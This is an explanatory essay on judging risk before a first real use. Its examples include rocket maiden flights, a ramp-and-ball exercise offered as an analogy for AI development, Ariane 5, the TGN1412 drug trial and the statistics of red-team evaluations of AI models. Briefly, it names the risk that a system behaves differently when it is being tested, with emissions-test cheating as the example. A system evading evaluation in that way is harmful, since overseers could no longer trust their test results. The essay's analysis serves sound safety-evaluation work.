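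The flight that prompted Slingshot's count shows why engineers can tolerate such odds. Spectrum, a 28-metre rocket built by the German company Isar Aerospace, took off from Norway on March 30, 2025. After about 21 seconds it began to steer too hard, and some ten seconds later the automatic safety system shut down its engines. It fell into the sea and exploded. The company's chief executive called the flight a great success, which Slingshot found a little unconvincing. But Isar had in effect used the maiden flight as a test, since the rocket carried instruments to measure the vibration and acceleration a satellite would experience instead of a customer's satellite, and the company could investigate what went wrong.

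Decades of practice do not seem to have made first flights much safer. After SpaceX's first rocket, Falcon 1, crashed on its debut in 2006, The Space Review counted the first orbital attempts of rocket families going back to Sputnik. It found 25 successes, 2 partial successes and 21 failures, a failure rate of 44%, almost the same as Slingshot's 45%. Seradata's *Analysis and Data*, an older analysis of the database that Slingshot uses, reported as a sign of improvement that only 3 of 10 brand-new rockets since 2000 had failed on their first flight, compared with half since 1990. Slingshot's later figure suggests that ten flights were too few to show a trend. Comparing older and recent rockets is imperfect, because many recent ones come from new companies, which might have done even worse with the methods of the 1960s.

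Experience makes a large difference. Cross and Vesely (2018), in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, looked at first and second flights of American rockets whose developers already had at least five successful launches. Of these 151 flights, 15 failed, or about 10%. In Slingshot's data, 25 of 66 first and second flights failed, or 38%.

The two counts also define a new rocket differently. Cross and Vesely, who worked for NASA, included existing rockets with a significant change, such as another engine or upper stage, so many of their "first" flights used mostly proven parts. The lower failure rate they found is partly evidence of skill and partly evidence that a first try is easier when less of it is new, but their data can't separate the two effects.

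Nine of the 15 failures also involved parts that work late in the ascent, with three each in upper-stage engines, stage separation, and the release of the fairing, the shell that protects the satellite. These parts operate at high speed and in very thin air, conditions that are hard to reproduce on the ground. Nine failures are too few to prove that this is the reason, but we would expect this pattern if failures are concentrated where tests least resemble flight.

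Engineers can calculate a new rocket's risk from the risks of its parts. Suppose one part fails with probability p and the rocket has n of them, any one of which can ruin the flight. If they fail independently, the probability that at least one fails is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For example, Cross and Vesely put the risk for an upper-stage engine on an early flight at 2.03%, so two of them give a risk of about 4.0%. They repeated this for each kind of part in an imaginary rocket with a total of seven engines and solid motors, and estimated a 13.4% chance, or about 1 in 7, that its first flight would fail. The estimate drops to 7.0% after one successful flight and to 1.3%, or 1 in 75, after ten flights without a failure.

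These numbers come from the record of early flights. The usual engineering risk models give much lower numbers because they describe a mature rocket whose worst faults people have already found and corrected. They largely leave out mistakes in design and installation, poor quality control, and faults that appear only when the whole system runs together. Such a model may be quite accurate for the fiftieth flight, but Cross and Vesely think the real risk on a first flight can be ten times the model's estimate.

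Knowledge from earlier rockets can reduce the risk before launch. In one worked example, Cross and Vesely assumed that the solid motors, the upper-stage engines and some of the steering equipment had already flown successfully on other vehicles. They treated these parts as having five previous flights, which lowered the estimated risk from 13.4% to about 9%. Most of the remaining risk came from the new parts. They also warned that new technology may fail in ways that have never been recorded. Reusing evidence can go badly wrong if the new rocket uses an old part under different conditions, as happened with the European rocket Ariane 5.

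### A ball, a ramp and a cup

*Lessons On How To Get Things Right On The First Try* (John Wentworth and David Lorell, 2023) describes a tabletop version of the problem, a workshop exercise that Wentworth had run several times. A metal ball rolls down a flexible toy-car track, off its end, and falls to the floor. Participants have to say where to put a cup so that the ball lands in it, and they get only one full run.

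They can measure anything they like, throw the ball through the air, or roll it down the ramp and stop it at the bottom. Wentworth discourages tests that cover much more than half of the full run, because the exercise is meant to resemble AI development, where people don't know exactly when a system might suddenly become dangerous, so they need to leave a margin.

Most people begin with textbook physics. If the ball drops a height h along the ramp and all the energy goes into forward motion, its speed v at the end is

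v = √(2gh),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. If the ball leaves the ramp horizontally, at a height H above the floor, it lands at a distance

d = v √(2H/g).

The participant whom Wentworth and Lorell call Alison got a speed of 3.4 metres per second and a distance of 0.8 metres this way. She then remembered that a rolling ball also spins, which takes up some of the energy. For a solid ball that rolls without slipping, the speed is √(10gh/7), about 15% lower. This correction alone would reduce the distance to about 0.68 metres. Alison included it and checked her arithmetic, but the ball missed the cup completely.

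She had noticed that the ramp bent when someone pushed it, but she left this out because it seemed too difficult to calculate. A cup 8 centimetres wide placed 80 centimetres away allows an error of 5% in either direction. The distance the ball travels is proportional to its speed, so the speed must also be right to within 5%. If bending and friction used up just a tenth of the ball's energy, the ball would be about 5% slower and would land on the rim.

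The other participant, Robert, split the problem into two parts, the ball's roll down the ramp and its fall afterwards. For the fall, he had someone drop the ball on camera and compared its position in each frame with the standard calculation for falling objects. They matched, so he could trust the calculation for that part. He then filmed the ball rolling to the bottom of the ramp. The video showed the ramp bending, and he started working out the ball's speed at various points to see how much this mattered, but then realised he needed only the speed at the end, which he could get from the distance the ball moved between frames. He repeated the measurement to check that it was consistent and calculated where to put the cup. At the last moment he moved the cup half an inch further out on a hunch. The ball went in, hit the back of the cup and knocked it over, which counted as a success.

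The method works because the ramp affects where the ball lands only through the ball's velocity as it leaves. Two ramps with different shapes and friction will send the ball to the same place if it leaves them at the same height and velocity. Measuring the speed directly therefore includes the effects of bending, friction, spin and anything else nobody has thought of, while a calculation from the top of the ramp includes only what the person remembered to put in. Robert didn't need to know whether the bending was the main reason for Alison's miss, and Wentworth and Lorell say that even they don't know.

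The measured speed also carries over to the final run because Robert used the same ball on the same ramp and released it from the same place. The only new part of the final run was what happened after the ball left the ramp, and that couldn't change the speed at which it had left. He still needed a theory for the fall, but it was a simple one that he had checked separately. The skill lay in finding a point where he could measure the ball's speed instead of modelling it.

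Wentworth estimates that about 5 to 15% of people succeed, and that half of those are basically lucky. One of them forgot a factor of two in a simple calculation and happened to get the right answer. The ball consistently lands in the same spot, so most failures come from the predictions. Wentworth remembers only about four people who estimated the speed from video, and about half of them succeeded. Two successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 93%. People who think of measuring the speed may also be better at such problems. The physics is a stronger reason to prefer Robert's method than the success rate is.

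Measuring the right thing does not help if people then ignore the result. One group got one speed from the video and a different one from the energy calculation. Its members compromised by averaging the two, and they missed. If the calculation leaves out something important, the average still contains half of the calculation's error.

A reader of the exercise doubted that a perfect laboratory record would be enough. If a team got the ball into the cup in 100 out of 100 trials and then moved the equipment to another room for the demonstration, the reader thought the chance of a miss would still be at least 10%. Wentworth agreed, but said a careful person would retest parts of the setup in the new room without doing a complete run. For instance, they might film the ball on the ramp again in case the move had changed how the ramp bent.

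Another reader felt that Robert's solution was close to cheating because he ran the ball all the way down the ramp. Wentworth thought the exercise would be much harder without that. This limits what the exercise can teach about AI. Robert could test the full length of the ramp because he could see where it ended and knew that a ball stopped there would do no harm. Developers who want to measure a powerful AI just before it becomes dangerous may not know how close they are to that point.

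## Which differences between test and deployment matter

A team that moves its ramp and cup to another room should recheck the ramp but can ignore the colour of the walls. In most cases it is harder to tell which differences are relevant. Six questions help with this:

1. Is the thing people tested the thing they will use?
2. Did the tests cover the conditions of use?
3. Does the same mechanism produce the behaviour in both settings?
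4. Does the system behave the same way whether or not anyone is testing it?
5. Would the failure have had time and occasion to appear?
6. Where differences remain, does a well-tested theory predict their effect?

Crash tests of production cars do well on most of these questions. Other tests can do well on five of them and still mislead because of one relevant difference. But a good theory can make up for even very large differences, which is how engineers learn about a full-size car from a model no longer than a forearm.

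### Copies, conditions and time

People sometimes test one thing and use another without noticing. *Flight Unit Qualification Guidelines* (Welch, 2010) describes an instrument on a Mars lander that analysed soil in eight cells, each behind a pair of spring-loaded doors. When engineers tried out a test version on Earth, the doors caught on a bracket. The contractor changed the design and sent new drawings to the subcontractor that was modifying the flight version. But nobody had marked this change on the drawings, and the subcontractor made only the marked changes, so the flight version kept the old design. The project had also waived a full test of the assembled flight doors. On Mars the doors opened only partway, although the lander still got soil into the cells.

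For some parts, testing a faithful copy isn't enough. The strength of a glued joint or a composite panel depends on how well that particular one was made. NASA Goddard Space Flight Center's *Rules for the Design, Development, Verification, and Operation of Flight Systems* (2025) calls for a strength test of the actual structure that will fly, because it may have a flaw that samples and near-identical units lack.

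Tests can also use the right material under the wrong conditions. In another of Welch's cases, a contractor had trouble with a supplier and chose a different resin for part of a rocket nozzle. The new resin met the specification, other programmes had used it, and it passed a range of laboratory tests. But the laboratory measured its properties at room temperature, while the nozzle would reach nearly 1,600°C. One test did use heat, but it raised the temperature too slowly, which gave the gas inside the resin time to escape. When engineers fired a rocket motor on the ground, the resin heated much faster, its layers came apart, and the flame burned through. Two rockets with nozzles of the same material were already being prepared for launch.

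A test is also misleading if the system behaves differently because it is being tested. A learner driver may check the mirrors only while an examiner is watching, and some diesel cars had software that detected emissions tests and lowered emissions during them.

Other faults take time to appear. Welch describes a laser in which solder contaminated the gold wires, which ran hotter, corroded, and cracked after a month in flight. The wires had already broken several times during testing, but the supplier replaced them and said it would not happen again, and nobody looked for the underlying cause.

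To catch slow faults, NASA Goddard Space Flight Center wants most flight electronics to run for 1,000 hours before launch. The last 350 hours should be free of failures, and at least 200 of those should be in vacuum. The long run exposes parts that fail early and gives the electronics time to go through unusual combinations of internal states, which are too numerous to simulate. For the most important missions, the complete software should run continuously for at least 72 hours. Some faults, such as a program that slowly uses up its memory, appear only in long runs, so engineers who often restart the software during ground tests may never see them.

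A five-year mission lasts about 43,800 hours, so a 1,000-hour test covers about 2% of it. Engineers can speed up some kinds of ageing, for example by putting a part through years' worth of temperature changes in a few weeks. They then need a theory of how fatigue builds up to predict normal ageing from the accelerated test.

### Scale models

The theory of flow shows most clearly how people can draw a reliable conclusion from a test that differs greatly from real use. Moving air tends to keep moving, which is its inertia, while its viscosity, or internal friction, resists differences in speed between neighbouring layers. The Reynolds number measures the balance between the two effects:

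Re = ρvL/μ,

where ρ is the density of the air, v its speed relative to the car, L the length of the car and μ the viscosity of the air. If we rewrite the equations of flow with the car's own length and speed as the units, these four quantities appear only in this combination. Two flows around the same shape therefore have the same pattern if their Reynolds numbers match, as long as nothing outside these equations matters.

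A car 4.5 metres long, travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) through ordinary air, has a Reynolds number of about 9 million, taking the air's density as 1.2 kilograms per cubic metre and its viscosity as 0.000018 pascal-seconds. A 1:10 model in a wind of the same speed has a Reynolds number of only 900,000. Matching the car's Reynolds number in the same air would require a wind ten times as fast, at 300 metres per second.

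Testing at that speed would match one relevant number but create a mismatch in another, the Mach number, which is the ratio of the air's speed to the speed of sound (about 340 metres per second). The Mach number is about 0.09 for the car and 0.88 for the model. Air hardly compresses as it flows around the car, but near the speed of sound it compresses a great deal, and shock waves can form where it speeds up over the model's roof.

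They can match both by putting the air under pressure. At ten atmospheres, air is ten times as dense, but its viscosity and the speed of sound hardly change. A wind of 30 metres per second then gives the model the same Reynolds number and the same Mach number as the car. The drag force is

F = ½ρv²AC,

where A is the frontal area and C, the drag coefficient, is the same for both when the flows match. The model has a hundredth of the car's frontal area and sits in air ten times as dense, so it experiences a tenth of the drag. A reading of 36 newtons on the model means 360 newtons on the car.

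No practical test of a model ship matches both the friction and the waves that slow the real ship. Friction depends on the Reynolds number, while the waves depend on the Froude number, v/√(gL), where v is the ship's speed, L is its length and g is the acceleration due to gravity. A 1:25 model makes the right pattern of waves at a fifth of the ship's speed, but to match the Reynolds number in the same water it would have to go 25 times as fast as the ship. Naval engineers match the waves and calculate the friction separately, using formulas from other experiments. They know that the model test gives the wrong friction, and roughly how wrong it is.

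### How space engineers decide

No single number, like the Reynolds number for fluid flow, shows whether tests of a whole spacecraft match flight, so space engineers have turned the judgement into rules. One rule, "test as you fly", is to test the hardware and software in a state as close as possible to the one in which they will operate. NASA Goddard Space Flight Center acknowledges that space can't be fully simulated on Earth, so it expects each project to identify where its tests depart from flight, assess the risk of each departure and try to reduce it. Specialists from the different engineering divisions review the departures together, and their acceptance of one does not cover others found later. *Space Vehicle Checklist for Assuring Adherence to "Test-Like-You-Fly" Principles* (Dimmock, Maxwell and colleagues, 2009) provides a checklist for following the rule, drawn up by engineers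 from several companies and agencies.

Engineers also test beyond the conditions they expect. Qualification tests show that a design works with margin to spare, while acceptance tests check individual copies for bad workmanship. NASA Goddard Space Flight Center's *General Environmental Verification Standard (GEVS) for GSFC Flight Programs and Projects* (2021) sets qualification tests at 1.25 times the largest expected structural load and at temperatures 10°C beyond the predicted extremes. Acceptance tests use the expected load and temperatures 5°C beyond the predicted extremes. The extra severity allows for errors in the predictions and for small differences between copies.

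Full qualification is expensive, so project teams like to reuse designs that have already passed. "Qualification by similarity" lets them skip it for a new unit that is close enough to an old one. The standard requires at least three reviews. Engineers check that the old tests, taking into account any exceptions granted at the time, were at least as severe as the new mission. They look for changes in parts, materials or assembly that would invalidate the old result. They also check that the new unit has any modifications the old one needed to pass its tests. A unit that passes these reviews needs only acceptance tests.

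Welch's conditions are stricter. The old unit must have passed real qualification tests, because if it had qualified by similarity to a third unit, small differences could add up to a large one. It must also have worked properly after those tests without any performance waivers, and its records must still exist. Engineers then compare the two units' functions, environments, designs, manufacture and tests. The same manufacturer should have made both in the same facility with the same tools and processes. A project can usually replace a part with an equally reliable one from its approved list, but adding or removing parts usually rules out qualification by similarity, especially if they are moving parts, glass, crystals, magnetic devices or power converters.

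In practice few units qualify entirely by similarity. More often, specialists ask for extra tests of whatever has changed, and a review board decides whether those are enough. Welch leaves the dividing line to the specialists' judgement and experience. The rules require people to gather the evidence and write down their reasons, but they can't make that judgement for the specialists.

Engineers can place too much trust in heritage hardware, which is hardware that has flown before. NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center counts the environment and manner of use as part of a component's heritage, so the component needs to be qualified for any new environment or use.

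In one of Welch's cases, a project saved money by not testing its inherited radio amplifiers with the power on during the shock of small explosive charges. The flight team was therefore told not to operate them during certain events. They were off while the spacecraft pressurised its fuel tanks, and nobody heard from it again. The amplifiers may have had nothing to do with the loss, but because they were off, engineers had no signals from the critical minutes that might have explained it.

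Makers of large satellite fleets can also test in space. *Considerations for Proliferated Space Vehicle Qualification* (Juranek, McCarthy and colleagues, 2025) recommends launching a few "pathfinder" satellites before full production, so that engineers can correct design faults that appear only in orbit. If the design proves sound and the factory consistent, the maker can gradually move from testing every satellite to testing a sample. The pathfinders are exposed to real weightlessness and radiation, and a fleet of hundreds can survive the loss of a few. However, a few months in orbit can't show what happens to a satellite in its fifth year.

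### Ariane 5

The European rocket Ariane 5 first flew on June 4, 1996. About 40 seconds after the start of the flight sequence, it veered off course, broke up and exploded (ESA, *Ariane 501*, 1996). The independent inquiry board's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), traced the loss to software that had worked well on Ariane 4.

The software ran in the inertial reference system, a unit that uses gyroscopes and accelerometers to measure how the rocket is pointing and moving. About 30 seconds after lift-off, it had to convert a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit one, but the number was larger than 32,767, the most the 16-bit format can hold. The unit reported the error and shut down, as its specification required. The backup unit had shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier, because it ran the same software.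 The main computer then treated the error report as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had not happened.

On Ariane 4, the number could not get that large while the software was calculating it, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast. The calculation was useful only on the ground, where it helped to align the unit. On earlier rockets it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that controllers could quickly restart a countdown that had stopped at the last moment. They had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 did not need it, but the developers kept the software the same even though the flight had changed, presumably, Lions writes, because they thought it unwise to change something that worked.

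The developers had identified seven variables that might cause this kind of error and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected, partly to limit the computer's workload and partly because they believed those values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. The board found no evidence that anyone had checked this belief against trajectory data. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification.

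The supplier's tests had the same gap. They were rigorous and subjected the unit to environmental conditions harsher than Ariane 5 would produce, but they did not include Ariane 5's trajectory. A reviewer who compared only conditions such as vibration and temperature would have found nothing wrong. The team also ran many simulations of complete flights, but with a software stand-in for the unit. It had originally planned to include the real unit but decided against it in 1992, partly because the test signals would not be precise enough and partly because it considered the unit already qualified. The board accepted the technical arguments but thought it risky to assume that earlier tests, or use on Ariane 4, had shown that the unit would work on Ariane 5.

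A maiden flight is partly a first-try problem, but engineers could have found this fault on the ground by putting the unit on a turntable and feeding it simulated acceleration signals for the predicted flight. They knew the new trajectory and had the equipment, but did not recognise that the trajectory mattered to this unit. After the accident, simulations with the real trajectory reproduced the failure step by step. The board recommended that engineers list the hidden assumptions in all the flight software about the values it will receive, and check each one.

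### A drug that was safe in monkeys

On March 13, 2006, six healthy volunteers in London received a new drug, TGN1412, at about the same time. All six developed a life-threatening reaction and were in intensive care within 12 to 16 hours, according to *Cancer immunotherapy trials*. All survived. In earlier tests, monkeys had shown no ill effects from a dose 500 times as large, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *Duff reports on clinical trial safety* (2006).

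TGN1412 was an antibody for treating leukaemia and diseases in which the immune system attacks the body. It attached to CD28, a receptor on T cells, which are white blood cells that help direct immune responses. T cells normally need another signal besides the one from CD28 to become active, but TGN1412 could activate them through CD28 alone. Similar antibodies mainly multiplied the T cells that calm the immune system in rodents, but TGN1412 set off a cytokine storm in the volunteers, a massive release of the proteins immune cells use to signal to each other.

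The monkeys had seemed a good match for humans because the drug had the same target in both. Waibler, Sender and colleagues (2008), in *Signaling Signatures and Functional Properties of Anti-Human CD28 Superagonistic Antibodies*, found that the parts of CD28 outside and inside the cell were identical in humans and macaques. *TGN1412*, a review of the drug's history, reports a small difference in one macaque species, the rhesus monkey, in the region where the drug attaches. But the drug attached strongly to the T cells of both monkey species examined. When Waibler and colleagues treated human T cells with TGN1412 or a similar antibody, calcium inside the cells rose and stayed high, a signal that helps to activate them. Macaque T cells did not respond in this way.

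The usual explanation involves effector memory T cells, which develop after infections and react quickly to new ones. *TGN1412 Induces Lymphopenia and Human Cytokine Release in a Humanized Mouse Model* explains that a major group of macaque T cells loses CD28, the drug's target, on the way to becoming effector memory cells, while the human equivalents keep it. The drug therefore could not act in monkeys on the cells mainly responsible for the storm in humans. If so, the enormous dose gave false reassurance because a larger dose could not make up for a missing receptor. Engineers do learn something about a beam's margin by loading it to 1.25 times its expected load, because the extra load acts through the same mechanism as the expected load.

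Laboratory rodents were a poor guide for a different reason. Their keepers protect them from infection, so they do not develop any effector memory cells. The relevant difference was in the animals' living conditions as well as their species.

Human cells in a dish had not given a clear warning either, because the conditions in the dish differed from those in the body. Bartholomaeus, Semmler and colleagues (2014), in *Cell contact-dependent priming and Fc interaction with CD32+ immune cells*, confirmed that fresh human blood cells react only moderately to TGN1412. The cells released large amounts of cytokines only after the researchers had grown them packed closely together, as they are in body tissue.

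The explanation may still be incomplete. An antibody's other end can attach to receptors on other immune cells, and *Living in LALA land* argues that researchers seem to have underestimated the part this played. Even so, Science|Business' *Action needed from industry in wake of disastrous drug trial* reports that the official expert group concluded the tests had met the regulations of the time but had not predicted a safe dose for humans.

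### The extrapolator's circle

Scientists may not have been able to know beforehand that monkeys were the wrong guide. According to *Translational Rodent Models for Research on Parasitic Protozoa*, the difference between monkeys' and humans' effector memory cells was unknown in 2006. To rely on monkeys, scientists have to know that monkeys and humans respond alike in the relevant respects. But to know that, they seem to need to know already how humans respond, which would make the monkeys unnecessary. The philosopher Daniel Steel, who discussed this problem in a 2008 book on extrapolation in biology and social science, calls it the extrapolator's circle.

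Steel replies that people can often show that two settings are alike with only partial knowledge of the second. They first work out, step by step, how the effect comes about in the test setting. Then they compare the two settings only at the steps where a difference is likely. They can also skip many early steps, because an early difference that affects the outcome should show up at a later step.

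Steel's main example is aflatoxin B1, a mould poison that readily causes liver cancer in rats but hardly ever in mice. Nobody could feed it to people to find out which animal they resemble. But the poison can cause cancer only after the liver converts it into a form that binds to DNA, and scientists can compare the DNA damage in different species. Rats were the better guide to humans by this measure. Robert used the same logic in the ramp exercise when he measured the ball's speed only at the bottom.

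For TGN1412, this advice would have been partly right. The reassuring comparison between humans and monkeys was at the start of the chain, where the drug attaches to the cell. Waibler and colleagues found the difference further along, in how the cells responded, which required human cells but no human volunteers. Another comparison at a later step has since shown that baboons' effector memory cells do carry CD28, which makes baboons more suitable for testing such drugs.

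But the later comparison can mislead as well. Scientists who had compared cytokine release from fresh human blood cells and monkey cells might have seen little reaction in either and concluded that the two species were alike. To avoid this mistake, they would have needed to know that cells in a dish can behave differently from cells in the body, which is the original problem on a smaller scale. Even after the accident, a team of 20 government researchers who knew what reaction to look for took six months to reproduce it in human cells.

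Steel's method also helps little when a safety test finds no harm. Aflatoxin gave rats cancer, so scientists could trace how it did so and then look for the same steps in people. TGN1412 did the monkeys no visible harm, so there was no harmful process to trace. Scientists could trace how the drug produced its intended effect, but a dangerous side effect may involve none of the steps they compare. Steel's reply is therefore more convincing about whether a known effect will also occur elsewhere than about whether a new setting holds an unknown danger.

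For Ariane 5 the circle was hardly an obstacle, because engineers could calculate the new trajectory before the flight. With a scale model, the theory of flow supplies the missing knowledge about the full-size car. Where neither calculation nor theory is good enough, people can sometimes try a small amount of the real thing. Outsourcing-Pharma reports that after the TGN1412 trial, the expert group recommended giving high-risk new drugs to one volunteer at a time and waiting before treating the next. The first volunteer would still have become seriously ill, but the researchers could have stopped before treating the other five.

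## How much a record of passed tests proves

Giving a new drug to one volunteer at a time limits how many people an unexpected side effect can harm, but one volunteer staying healthy is weak evidence that the drug is safe. A drug that harms one person in ten will usually not harm the first person who takes it. A record of passed tests is limited in this way even when test conditions exactly match real use, and this limit is the easiest to calculate.

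### When the environments match

The *failure rate*, p, is the probability that one trial or one use ends in the failure of interest. If the trials are independent, the probability of getting through n of them without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers with a clean record can ask how large p would have to be before that record became surprising. By convention they usually draw the line at a probability of 5%:

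(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

By the statistical rule of three, if n independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate can be put below about 3/n with 95% confidence. So 300 trials without a failure support an upper limit of 1%, and 3,000 support a limit of 0.1%. The 95% means that if the true failure rate were above the limit, a record without failures would occur less than 5% of the time.

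Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, written for the research organisation RAND Corporation, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. In 2013, crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no deadlier per mile, a developer would need to drive them about 275 million miles (3/0.0000000109) without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. When the report came out, Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles.

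Testing takes the fewest miles when no one dies. Suppose the cars kill people at the same rate as human drivers, and researchers want to estimate that rate to within 20% with 95% confidence. The relative error shrinks with the square root of the number of deaths, so they need about 96 deaths (1.96/√96 = 0.2). Recording that many would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars. The rule of three doesn't fit Waymo's 271 million driverless miles neatly, because the rule assumes a constant failure rate and the software kept changing.

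### How far a clean result should change our minds

The rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate, but people often have to choose between hypotheses, such as that a new AI model is safe enough to release or that it isn't. For that they need the *likelihood ratio*, how many times more probable a result is under one hypothesis than under another. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates this ratio for red-team tests, in which testers try to get a model to produce something harmful.

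Kaur compares two hypotheses about a model: it produces harmful output at a rate p, or at half that rate. If n independent prompts all come back clean, the result favours the safer hypothesis by a factor of

[(1 − p/2)/(1 − p)]ⁿ.

AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. The table applies the formula to a run that passes all 520, starting from even odds between the two hypotheses.

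| Harm rate under the worse hypothesis | Factor in favour of the safer one | Probability of the worse one, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13.7 | 6.8% |
| 0.1% | 1.30 | 43.5% |
| 0.01% | 1.03 | 49.4% |
| 0.001% | 1.003 | 49.9% |

If the worse model produces harmful outputs 1% of the time, it would produce about five in 520 attempts, so seeing none would be surprising. If its rate is 0.001%, neither model would be likely to produce any, so seeing none does little to distinguish them. The same record of passed tests can therefore provide good evidence about rude replies but almost none about a rare catastrophe.

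How much evidence is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before testing. A clean result then has to be 100 times as likely from a safe model as from an unsafe one. Kaur calculates that this takes 915 prompts at a harm rate of 1%, and 92,097 at 0.01%.

Kaur also finds that at 1%, seeing no harmful outputs provides 1.4 times as much evidence as seeing one. Both results favour the safer hypothesis, because the worse model would produce about five harmful outputs. When harms are rare, the two results favour opposite hypotheses, and one harmful output is far stronger evidence than none. At 0.001%, one harmful output favours the worse hypothesis by almost two to one.

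These figures assume that every prompt is an independent trial. But benchmark writers produce many prompts by rewording templates, and a model that refuses one version will tend to refuse the others. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each family and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts to a family and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts count as about 153 independent ones. The rule of three then gives an upper limit on the failure rate of about 2% instead of 0.6%. Kaur treats this correction as an approximation, but any positive correlation makes a record with no failures less informative.

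A better test can provide stronger evidence of safety than a longer one. Suppose an expert's attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails against a new model, that single result favours safety by a factor of nine (0.9/0.1), as much as about 4,400 clean prompts when the harm rate is 0.1%. Kaur chose these percentages as an illustration. To get real ones, testers would have to try the attack on a model they know to be unsafe, and almost no laboratory reports how often its methods succeed on such a model. The success rate on acceptable models matters as well, because if an attack breaks 90% of both kinds, its failure against a new model is no evidence of safety.

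### Software that must almost never fail

Aircraft engineers faced the same problem decades earlier with stricter requirements, because some flight software has to fail less than once in a billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, which would run for an average of ten billion hours before failing. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

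Butler and Finelli of NASA examined two ways around this. One is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. In an experiment with one program, the chance of failure on each input was 98% after the first fix and less than 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target. At ten inputs a second, finding the last one would take about 340,000 years on average. The extrapolation also depends on the trend holding at failure rates nobody had observed.

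Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found similar diminishing returns in the testing of a command and control system. After 40 failures and repairs, the total testing time was 22 times the program's estimated average time to its next failure, and after 130 it was 70 times. Testing tends to find the most frequent faults first, so the remaining ones are harder to find and removing them helps less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the only direct way to check is to run the repaired program for a long time.

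Redundancy is the other way to get around the limits of testing. Separate teams write three versions of a program, and the system acts on the majority's answer. If each version fails once in a million runs, the failures are independent, and the program runs once a second, the chance that two versions fail together within an hour is about one in 100 million. If the failures aren't independent, the chance could be as high as about one in 100. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs, and versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so different programmers get the same ones wrong. Checking that joint failures are rare enough in a particular system would take about as long as testing the whole system directly.

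Littlewood and Strigini also give a simple formula for someone who starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate. After watching it run for t₀ hours without a failure, that person should put the probability of another t hours without one at

t₀/(t₀ + t).

If a program has run for some time without failing, that record alone justifies only a one-half probability that it will run for the same length of time again without failing. A thousand hours without failure justify even odds on the next thousand, and even odds on a billion hours require observing a billion hours without failure first. Greater confidence requires knowing something else about the program.

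A good record on earlier projects gives only limited confidence in the next one. If a development method has succeeded on all n projects so far, and people knew nothing about it beforehand, the probability that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes this is about 92%, and even that assumes the next project resembles the earlier ones. Littlewood and Strigini thought that combining the track record with long testing would increase confidence, but not by several orders of magnitude.

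### A known difference in the mix

The tests discussed so far have had the same mix of conditions as real use. If the mixes differ but testers know both, they can correct for the difference. They measure the failure rate in each condition, then average the rates, weighting each by that condition's share of real use.

Suppose a car's braking system fails in 1% of trials on dry roads and 5% on wet ones. If half of the trials were wet, the overall result is 3%. A customer who drives on wet roads 90% of the time should expect a failure rate of

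0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 5% = 4.6%.

The brakes and their performance on each kind of road haven't changed. The 3% figure depended on both the brakes and the testers' choice of roads.

The correction is only as reliable as the evidence for each condition. If 1,000 trials, 990 dry and ten wet, produced no failures, the rule of three puts the failure rate for that mix below 0.3%. But the ten wet trials alone can't rule out a failure rate of 26% on wet roads, where this customer mostly drives.

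If testers never tried the brakes in snow, they have no failure rate for snow to reweight. They can still put useful bounds on the overall failure rate if snow is rare. Suppose snow makes up 2% of this customer's driving, and the rest has the 4.6% failure rate. The overall rate then lies between 4.5%, if the brakes never fail in snow, and 6.5%, if they always do. For a customer in northern Norway, who drives in snow much more often, the range would be too wide to be useful.

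Reweighting also assumes that the rate for each condition carries over, for example that a wet test track is as slippery as a wet street. And it requires people to divide the environment into conditions, which is often the main obstacle with software. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini wrote that engineers could not use a program's reliability in one environment to predict it in another, because they did not know how to describe what made an environment demanding.

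### An unknown difference

Often nobody knows whether a relevant difference exists. Let d be the chance that it does, p the failure rate in tests, and q the failure rate in use if the difference is there. If it isn't there, the failure rate in use is p. The probability that a particular use fails is then

P(failure) = (1 − d)p + dq.

Suppose the engineers think there is a 10% chance of a relevant difference, which would make the system fail 30% of the time.

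| Chance of a relevant difference, d | Failure rate in tests, p | Failure rate if the difference is there, q | Probability of failure in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.3 | 0.0309 |
| 0.1 | 0.000001 | 0.3 | 0.0300 |
| 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.3 | 0.0160 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.15 | 0.0159 |

From the first row to the second, the failure rate in tests falls by a factor of 1,000. To support the lower rate with a clean record, the engineers would need about three million trials instead of 3,000. Yet the probability of failure in use drops by only 3%, and more trials can't bring it below dq, which is 0.03. Halving either d or q almost halves that probability.

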